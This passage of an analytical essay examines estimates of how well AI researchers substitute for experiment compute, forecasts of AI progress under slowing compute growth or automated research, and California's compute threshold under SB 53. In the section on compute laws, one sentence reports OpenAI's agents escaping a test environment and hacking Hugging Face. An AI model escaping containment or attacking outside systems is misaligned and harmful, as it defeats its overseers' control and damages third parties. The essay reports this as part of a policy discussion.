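2. Since ln E = ln K + ln x − ln C, and x is fixed, this becomes

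ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln C + constant

The second regression therefore adds training compute to the first as a control. Whitfill and Wu ran both regressions on their 27 observations, and repeated them on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
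| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu treat −0.10 as zero, which would mean that ten times as many researchers with the same number of experiments would discover nothing more.

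The standard errors in the table are probably too small. Whitfill and Wu calculated most of them by treating each lab's observations as one cluster, which is unreliable with only four clusters. They also simulated errors in every variable, based on how much they trusted each one, and this raised the main standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42. This gives 95 percent ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first model and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The second range includes 0.5, a typical value for machines and workers in factories.

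### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ in their assumptions about biased technical change. In the baseline, a unit of experiment compute is always equally useful, while in the second model it becomes less useful in exact proportion to the growth of the newest AI models. In the earlier example, the wage rises 1.5-fold a year relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher rises 2.2-fold. The baseline then gives a σ of 2, and the second model gives 0.5 if training runs grow 3.3-fold a year.

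At that rate, the price of a near-frontier experiment rises 2.2-fold a year relative to researchers' wages. The lab runs a third fewer experiments per researcher each year but spends a growing share of its money on experiments, as firms do when they can't easily replace one input with another.

The truth may lie between the two models' assumptions, but that wouldn't put σ between their estimates. If the smallest useful experiment grows 1.2-fold a year, the same data imply a σ of 3. If it grows 1.8-fold, experiments become more expensive relative to researchers, yet labs run more of them per researcher, which no value of σ can explain. Above 2.2-fold, σ rises from zero, reaching 0.5 at 3.3-fold. Nobody has measured this growth rate, and a modest change in it can shift the estimate from strong substitutes to perfect complements.

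That growth rate depends on x, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant. In 2022, Hoffmann's team chose the size of Chinchilla using experiments with at most about a 200th of its compute, so x was at least 200 for that question. But using the second model requires knowing whether x has changed over time. If labs learned to extrapolate further, so that x grew as fast as their training runs, the baseline model would be correct. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow.

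How much researchers can learn from small experiments probably depends on the kind of research. The tricks found in the NanoGPT speedrun gave similar gains in a model 12 times as large, so researchers could have found them at any time with small experiments. The Transformer's advantage over older networks widened with scale, so small tests would have understated it. Reinforcement learning is even harder to study at small scale, because a small pretrained model may not be able to learn what a lab wants to teach a large one. A lab that shifts its research towards reinforcement learning may therefore need larger experiments even if nothing else changes.

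### Training compute on both sides of the equation

The second estimate has a further problem. Because Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute to a third of training compute for every lab and year, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression:

ln C − ln 3 − ln H = σ·ln(w/r) + b·ln C + constant

Here b is the coefficient that the regression estimates for training compute. Rearranging gives

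ln H = (1 − b)·ln C − σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Experiment compute has dropped out of the regression, which now measures only whether labs with the same training compute employ fewer people when labour is expensive relative to compute. A σ near zero means that headcount did not respond to relative prices. This could have many causes, including that the headcounts cover product and operations staff, whom labs hire to serve customers.

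This regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation for the same reason. Training compute has grown far more than headcount, so most of the variation in compute per worker comes from training compute, which the regression also includes as a control.

The theory offers a test that the paper doesn't report. It requires b to equal 1 − σ, so the headcount equation should be

ln H = σ·(ln C − ln(w/r)) + constant

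Under this equation, headcount would stay constant if σ were zero, because a fixed number of experiments would need a fixed number of researchers, but the labs' headcounts grew rapidly. In the worked example, headcount grows 1.5-fold a year and the equation gives a σ of 0.5. The regression can produce a σ near zero only because it lets b take another value.

#### The effect of errors in training compute

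Errors in the training-compute figures can push the estimate to zero or below. Suppose that the second model and the one-third ratio are both exactly right, and that training compute grows three times as fast as the relative wage on a log scale, as in the worked example. Let s be the share of random error in the variation in recorded training compute that relative prices don't explain. The regression then gives, on average,

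estimated σ = true σ × (1 − 3s)

If the true σ is 0.5, an error share of 10 percent lowers the estimate to 0.35, a share of one-third lowers it to zero, and a share of 40 percent lowers it to −0.10, the published figure. The published figure is therefore compatible with a true σ of 0.5, although this calculation doesn't show that 0.5 is the correct value.

Errors of this size are plausible because Whitfill and Wu reused the previous year's training compute in years when a lab released no major model. The recorded compute therefore changes in jumps, while the lab hires steadily.

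The same problem weakens the best argument against the baseline model. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute as a control should not change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. When they first posted their results online, they leaned towards the second model for this reason, but admitted that the logic was "far from airtight".

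Errors in training compute would lower the estimate even if the baseline were correct. In the worked example, the estimate would fall from 2 by three times the error share. An error share of one-third would lower it to 1, and only a share of 70 percent would lower it to −0.10. The large drop therefore still counts against the baseline, but less than it appears to.

### What researchers and chips are worth to a lab

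Both regressions assume that labs buy each input until its benefit matches its price. One reader of the online version argued that labs plainly don't do this. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, 1 percent more researchers would raise output about 2.5 times as much as 1 percent more chips, and a lab minimising its costs would spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. The reader put the actual spending ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that.

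Whitfill replied that the best available figures were for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That 0.7 ratio of salaries to compute reduces the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold. But he accepted the general point. Rapid hiring has costs beyond wages, and large buyers of chips may get discounts. He suggested that adding the previous year's headcount to the regression might correct for part of this.

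A gap that never changed would not affect the estimate of σ, because the regression constant would absorb it. But if a 3.5-fold gap opened gradually over ten years because hiring became harder than wages reflect, the baseline estimate of σ in the worked example would fall from 2 to 1.5. The reader's figures for the value of researchers and chips were also guesses, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

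A second reader pointed out that the paper's method gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10^25 operations of research compute for 2023 and 2024, which would have cost around $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent more than 30 times that in 2024 alone. Whitfill answered that undercounting compute does not bias the baseline estimate as long as the size of the undercount is unrelated to relative prices. That is correct, but both the undercount and relative prices may well have risen over time. If the ratio of actual to estimated compute grew from 1 to 30 over a decade, correcting for it would raise σ in the worked example from 2 to about 2.8 in the baseline model and lower it from 0.5 to 0.1 in the second model. Better data could therefore widen the gap between the two models.

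Readers also pointed out that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If a lab can run the same test with less compute, the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the rental price of chips. Whitfill agreed that the baseline estimate would then be wrong. With the 8-month halving time from Ho's 2024 study, σ in the worked example falls from 2 to 1.3. The second model is unaffected because the newest AI models benefit from the same algorithms, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

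Finally, the data measure only the number of employees. AI systems could also work faster than people or have better ideas, and labs have never been able to buy much of either. A researcher who picks the right experiment first saves more compute than ten researchers who each want to run their own experiment. Whitfill acknowledges that the model treats all labour as identical, so its σ may be a poor guide to what more capable researchers could do with few chips.

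### Other studies of researchers and compute

Besiroglu and colleagues accounted for the quality of labour more carefully in their study of 151 computer-vision models. They measured researchers' skill with a neural network that explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in outcomes such as publication success, while standard linear models explained less than 20 percent. They estimated that a competitive firm using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as other US science and engineering research, where equipment typically accounts for 3 to 20 percent of spending.

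However, their data record the compute behind each published model and how well that model performed. This combines the two production functions, since either a good idea or longer training can improve a model's performance. A study of research alone would need to measure how much the methods it produced improved later models. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* uses a Cobb-Douglas function, so, like Besiroglu's main model, it assumes a σ of 1 instead of estimating it.

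Work from 2026 has refined the theory but produced no new estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, leaves open whether experiment compute will become a bottleneck. Its model distinguishes experiment compute from the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues name how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish these figures. The figures could replace the assumption that experiment compute is always a third of training compute.

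*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also uses a σ below 1, but its σ describes how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. "Compute" in its model means the chips that run automated researchers, and the paper leaves experiments for future work.

### How labs divide their compute

The one-third ratio comes from OpenAI's reported spending in 2024, about $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training. That split is doubtful even for 2024. One reader calculated that $3 billion would pay for about 50 training runs the size of GPT-4's, far more than OpenAI needed for the models it released, so some of the training spending probably went to experiments. If half of it did, OpenAI spent $2.5 billion on experiments and $1.5 billion on final training runs, and the true ratio was five times the one used in the regressions.

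Anthropic has since disclosed a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. This confirms that research and training are Anthropic's main uses of compute, but the figures don't show how much went to experiments rather than to training the released models.

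In September 2026 Anthropic also published a breakdown of its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one reason the company gave for tracking compute is that outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research. Safety research took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July.

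Summaries of the breakdown disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. Only the first reading would help estimate how much compute AI researchers use, and neither gives the amount that went to experiments. A single week could also be unusual, for example if a large training run was starting or ending.

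Later data would at least provide much more variation in compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Most of that growth came after Whitfill and Wu's sample ends.

But the assumption that labour consists only of people no longer holds. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic classified 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 as led by Claude, and over 90 percent as at least a collaboration with it. None was fully autonomous. To update the regressions, an analyst would have to count Claude's work as labour and estimate its price. The chips that run Claude as a researcher would count as labour and those that test its ideas as experiment compute, although both may appear on the same bill.

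Suppose a lab's research compute grows tenfold and all of the increase goes to running AI researchers. An analyst using the old definitions would record a tenfold rise in experiment compute per worker. But the lab has added labour without gaining compute for more experiments. The regression would count the extra labour as extra compute, even though it is supposed to distinguish the two.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

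AI assistance may also be a natural experiment. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the effect on progress should depend partly on how well labour can replace experiment compute.

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by Globaia, the main result was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

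Even if training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, research compute could still explain part of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If AI doubles the researchers' productivity and the lab also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent would leave 44 percent as AI's direct contribution.

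How to divide the credit between AI and compute is partly a matter of definition, since on this account Anthropic used the extra chips because of AI's help. The argument also assumes that Anthropic could get more compute without paying more per unit. If chips are scarce, or a lab has to take them from paying customers, the best response would be to increase compute by less, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

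Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas function, and a short calculation supports this. In any production function where doubling both inputs doubles the output, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of compute to effective labour. If the price of a chip and the value of progress don't change, a lab should keep that ratio constant. If its effective labour doubles, it should double its compute too, whatever the value of σ. For the same reason, a large increase in Anthropic's research compute would not show that compute and labour are complements.

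A lab that could not get more compute would provide better evidence. The table shows how much research effort would rise under the CES function with equal weights if AI multiplied effective labour but experiment compute stayed fixed.

| σ | Effective labour rises 4-fold | Effective labour rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 2.0-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 | 2.3-fold | 30-fold |

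METR's estimate of the speed-up would be too imprecise to distinguish between the values in the first column even if Anthropic's experiment compute had been fixed. The differences become obvious only after a much larger increase in labour.

The interviews suggest that compute is a growing constraint, though the available account is third-hand. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, quotes one Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on writing code. Others described trying many more experiments at once. But researchers would notice a shortage of compute in either model, because more labour makes each chip more valuable at any σ short of perfect substitution.

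According to the same summary, METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following twelve months. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can use more chips for research, which would make the forecast compatible with either a low or a high σ.

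## Forecasts when compute growth slows

Compute growth may slow if investors balk at the cost or if chips, power or land run short. The effect on AI progress would depend on how well other inputs can replace compute. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out dates for one pessimistic case by forecasting METR's time horizon. Their main version assumes that nothing can replace experiment compute in research.

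### From compute growth to time horizon

Let T be the time horizon, C training compute, K experiment compute and A the quality of the algorithms. In the steps below, growth(X) means the yearly change in the natural logarithm of X, so a quantity that quadruples every year has a growth rate of ln 4, or about 1.39.

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute: T = F(A × C). If 1 percent more effective compute raises T by h percent, then growth(T) = h · [growth(A) + growth(C)].
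2. Algorithms improve through experiment compute alone: dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · K^λ. Dividing by A gives growth(A) = θ · K^λ / A^β. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find.
3. When K grows steadily, growth(A) settles at a constant rate. This can happen only if K^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so growth(A) = (λ/β) · growth(K).
4. If C and K both stay in fixed proportion to total research and development compute, R, then growth(T) = h · (1 + λ/β) · growth(R).

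Time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which implies that h was constant too. If h stays constant, the growth rate of time horizon will stay proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, would then lengthen the doubling time of the time horizon from seven months to fourteen.

In this model, better algorithms can't make up for the missing training compute, because the slowdown also reduces the growth of the experiments that produce them.

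Algorithmic progress would respond to slower compute growth with a delay. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is on the order of months at recent growth rates. It is roughly ln 2 / (λ · growth(K)), so with λ = 1 it is six months if experiment compute quadruples each year and one year if it doubles. A smaller λ makes both longer. The forecast leaves out this lag, so it predicts somewhat too much slowing in the first year or two.

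#### The check on two model families

If h is constant, log time horizon plotted against log training compute should form a straight line for each family of models that share the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

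Across 30 points, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within groups. The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest short of data. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss, the share of variation explained rose to 95 percent. The estimate of h was 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

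The check covers only the first step of the derivation. It does not test the more disputed claim that research slows down when experiment compute does.

### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. On these assumptions, compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

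If compute growth slows, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. For one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, it would be only about two years.

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the progress that remains when it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months. A milestone four doublings away then takes 56 months instead of 28, and one eight doublings away takes 112 instead of 56. A model's 80 percent time horizon is shorter than its 50 percent time horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach one month after the slowdown begins and is delayed longer.

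The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delays. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which h falls as compute grows, and it matched the data slightly better than a straight line. With that curve, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. Because a slight bend in 30 data points changes the forecast this much, the forecast is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about any particular year.

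### Adding researchers to the model

The forecast gives researchers no role of their own. An extension in the paper's appendix replaces K^λ with (K^(1−a) · L^a)^λ, where L is research labour and a is its exponent. The combination of labour and experiment compute is now Cobb-Douglas, with a σ of 1. Repeating the derivation gives

growth(T) = h · {[1 + (λ/β)(1 − a)] · growth(R) + (λ/β) · a · growth(L)}

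For example, if λ/β = 1 and a = 0.55, the labour exponent that Tadepalli uses for Anthropic, then the bracket in front of growth(R) is 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 and the coefficient on growth(L) is 0.55. Suppose compute and labour at first grow at the same rate, normalised to 1.

| Situation | From compute | From labour | Total | Share of original pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1.45 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 100 percent |
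| Compute growth halves | 0.725 | 0.55 | 1.275 | 64 percent |
| Labour growth also doubles | 0.725 | 1.10 | 1.825 | 91 percent |

Halving compute growth therefore slows AI progress to 64 percent of its original pace, compared with 50 percent in the main model. If labour then grows twice as fast, almost all of the slowdown disappears.

The paper's own figures give labour a higher exponent, 0.67, with λ/β at 0.95, but the result is worse, as halving compute growth still lowers the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent. OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, so labour contributed little to the original pace. If staff in the example above grew 1.6-fold a year and compute fourfold, 56 percent of the original pace would remain after the slowdown, and doubling the growth rate of staff would raise that only to 67 percent.

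The favourable result of 91 percent therefore requires labour to grow extremely fast. If both inputs initially grow fourfold a year, doubling labour's exponential growth rate means it grows 16-fold a year, which only AI systems doing research could supply. A compute shortage would limit how many of these systems could run, unless each needed less compute. Whitfill and colleagues add that compute and staff depend on the same investment. If investors cut back, growth in both slows, and the result in the example returns to 50 percent.

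The assumption that σ is 1 matters even more. It makes the function Cobb-Douglas, so labour keeps its exponent of 0.55 however abundant it becomes, whereas in a CES function with any other σ, labour's influence on research effort changes with the mix of labour and compute. The next table repeats the last row of the example with the same starting weights, after compute growth has fallen from fourfold to twofold a year and labour growth has risen from fourfold to 16-fold. It leaves out the lag in algorithmic progress.

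| σ between labour and experiment compute | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 percent | 60 percent | 51 percent |
| 1 | 91 percent | 91 percent | 91 percent |
| 2 | 91 percent | 108 percent | 118 percent |

Labour grows eightfold relative to compute each year, so the inputs soon become very unbalanced. At σ = 0.5, the extra labour adds almost nothing within two years, and the pace of progress is close to the main model's 50 percent. At σ = 2, progress is faster than before the slowdown. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ lie on either side of this range, so we can't tell from the existing evidence which row is right.

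The example also assumes that every gain in A is available at any scale. If some gains appear only as training runs grow, as the Transformer's did, slower growth in training compute would directly reduce measured algorithmic progress, and less than 64 percent would remain.

### What has happened since the forecast

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026), also from July, gives a total of $750 billion by 2030. The two July figures may not cover the same costs.

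The forecast depends on growth rates, so larger spending totals change it less than one might expect. If OpenAI spent 43 percent more every year, which is the gap between $600 billion and $856 billion, it would reach each level of compute only three months earlier while compute was quadrupling annually. Once growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same increase would bring each level forward by ten or eleven months. The revisions would matter much more if they delayed the slowdown itself, but a cumulative total doesn't show when the money is spent.

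Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimates from OpenAI's disclosed contracts that its spending on computing infrastructure will total $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. After such a peak, compute could grow only through better chips. However, spending under contracts signed by late 2026 will fall as they run out, and OpenAI will probably sign more. The estimate also assumes that every data centre opens on schedule.

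Both money and supply limit compute growth. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*, cite a New York Times report that OpenAI still considers itself very short of compute. They also report that Nvidia's chief executive said supply could meet only about 70 percent of demand, and that Broadcom, which is making a chip for OpenAI, expects land, power and buildings to determine when new capacity opens. Spending shows no sign of the slowdown yet, and Anthropic's has been rising about fourfold a year.

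#### Smaller training runs and faster progress

The fourth step of the model's derivation assumes that training and experiment compute grow together, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations while its total compute grew rapidly. If training compute stopped growing and experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, then with λ/β = 1 the time horizon would grow half as fast as before.

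Instead, progress sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index now rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and METR's time horizon doubles about every four months.

This doesn't refute the model, since an upper limit of 10^26 leaves room for growth below it and doesn't cover every AI model. In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's strongest line of models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He expects the company's next larger pretraining run, postponed until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27. But if training runs have grown slowly, something else has contributed more than the main model allows. Candidates include a higher return on experiments, a large one-off gain from reinforcement learning, and research labour supplied by AI.

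The acceleration also undermines the model's assumption that time horizon grows at a constant rate, because Epoch AI dates the change to 2024, within the period that Whitfill and colleagues used.

The dates are very sensitive to the doubling time. A working month of about 167 hours is 6.2 doublings longer than the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI reaches a one-month horizon in early 2029, in line with the paper's trend. If it doubles every four months, AI reaches that horizon in autumn 2027, and the four-year delay disappears because OpenAI's projected slowdown has not yet begun.

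Progress could still slow in proportion to compute growth. If the doubling time is now four months and halving compute growth makes it eight, progress would still be almost as fast as METR measured from 2019 to 2025. Nobody can test this until compute growth slows at a leading developer. According to Globaia, METR expected no clear bottleneck at Anthropic within a year, although its view changed several times during the assessment.

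### Laws that count operations

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. According to National Law Review, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The strictest duties apply only to developers who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

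In the A × C model, a developer training just below the threshold can reach capability F(A × 10^26), which rises every year as algorithms improve. The table shows how long it takes before a training run below the threshold can match a model trained above it.

| Training compute of the original model | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
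| 10^27 | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

These times would be longer if much of the measured progress appears only in larger runs, and shorter for a developer that can train on a stronger model's outputs.

Cheaper computing and continued investment could have the opposite effect and push many more models over 10^26 operations, the law firm Orrick warns in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It says lawmakers wanted to cover a few well-funded companies. Continuing to single out the leading developers would mean raising the threshold as their training runs grow, but tracking a fixed level of capability would mean lowering it as algorithms improve. At 3-fold annual progress, the capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a threshold that low would cover many smaller developers.

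Slower compute growth would weaken the second trend but not the first, so more of the strongest models would come from runs below the threshold. According to Anthropic's figures, this has already begun. Under SB 53, Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has ever begun a training run above 10^26 operations. But the law requires transparency reports for frontier models, and a Claude model trained with less compute would not count as one, however capable it was.

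The count of operations is also a loose measure of the hardware used, because chips perform more operations per second at lower numerical precision. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and older chips perform twice as many. Whether a model crosses the threshold could therefore depend on which number format the developer chooses.

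This problem is harder for international agreements. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances while inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters become sufficient, publication would also help anyone training in secret. Another reader concludes that a pause under such a plan couldn't last as long as hoped. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 operations.

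### Why legislators still use compute

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that they are crude but point out that the alternatives are harder to apply. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it starts, but can't test capabilities until it has a model. Compute also does well on the three criteria that the California Department of Technology must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions each year: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

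On this view, the threshold only has to identify the companies worth watching, and the state can revise it as the technology changes. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's narrow scope, provided that California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

That condition may be hard to meet. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. Amendments replaced this power with annual recommendations from the department to the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis. Changing the threshold therefore requires a new law. But the table above suggests that, within a year, models below the threshold can match the capabilities of one trained with three times the threshold compute.

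A better threshold would not close every gap. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's separate reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

California is considering rules that would rely less on size. In November 2026, its government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

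Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms and data lower loss, as more compute does, so a limit on loss would not loosen as training became more efficient. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could stay within a limit on loss alone and still make its model much more capable through later training.

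## Forecasts when AI does the research

The forecast of a compute slowdown did not include AI doing research, so research labour could grow only as fast as a company could hire. If AI systems can do the research, each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then look for the next improvement. Some experts expect this loop to compress several years of progress into one, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains. Others expect a bottleneck, such as the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms or the need for more compute.

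If AI did the research that improves AI, research labour would grow enormously while experiment compute would barely grow. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

### When progress keeps accelerating

The conditions for a software intelligence explosion follow from the research function, dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ. As in the slowdown forecast, β is 1 − φ, so the larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

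1. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms increase the research labour that the chips can supply. Let L grow as A^m. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, m is 1. If the researchers also become smarter, m is higher.
2. Dividing the research function by A gives growth(A) = θ · F(K, L)^λ / A^β. Progress accelerates as long as F^λ rises faster than A^β.
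3. K stays fixed, so σ determines how fast F can rise.

| σ | Research effort once AI labour is abundant | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Rises in proportion to L | m · λ/β > 1 |
| 1 | Rises as L^a, where a is labour's exponent | a · m · λ/β > 1 |
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | β < 0 |

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort. With σ = 1, a = 0.55 and m = 1, an explosion requires λ/β above 1.8. The slowdown forecast used 0.95, which falls just short even when σ is above 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the returns higher, easily high enough for an explosion if σ is 1.

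When σ is below 1, high returns can't keep the loop going forever, because F approaches its ceiling while A^β keeps rising. Growth eventually slows unless β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But if the ceiling is high, progress could still accelerate a great deal before research effort gets near it.

### How high the ceiling is

Forethought reconstructs an argument by Epoch AI that the ceiling is low. Epoch borrowed Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for US manufacturing, a σ of about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. If labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1, research effort is

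F = (0.5·K^−0.4 + 0.5·L^−0.4)^(−2.5)

If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^−0.4 shrinks to zero and F approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could therefore make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as now.

The table shows how research speed relative to the start depends on ρ when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
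|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | No ceiling |

The ceiling is also sensitive to the weights. At ρ = −0.4, it is 20 if compute has a weight of 0.3, but only 2.4 if that weight is 0.7.

Epoch also argued that an explosion at this σ would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought wasn't sure where that figure came from, but the function above gives a similar result. A 1 percent rise in labour raises F by 1/(1 + L^0.4) percent, which starts at 0.5 percent and falls as labour grows. With m = 1, progress accelerates only while this number exceeds β/λ. If λ/β is 3, acceleration ends once labour and algorithms have improved 5.7-fold. With λ = 1, the growth rate at that point would be only 15 percent above its starting level. If λ/β is 2 or less,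 progress never accelerates.

In the same calculation with ρ = −0.1, acceleration continues until algorithms are about 1,000 times as efficient. Raising σ from 0.71 to 0.91 therefore turns a brief speed-up into a very large one, yet that difference in σ would be hard to detect in any existing data.

### Objections to the ceiling

Forethought gives several reasons to distrust estimates of σ based on factory data. In the studies behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

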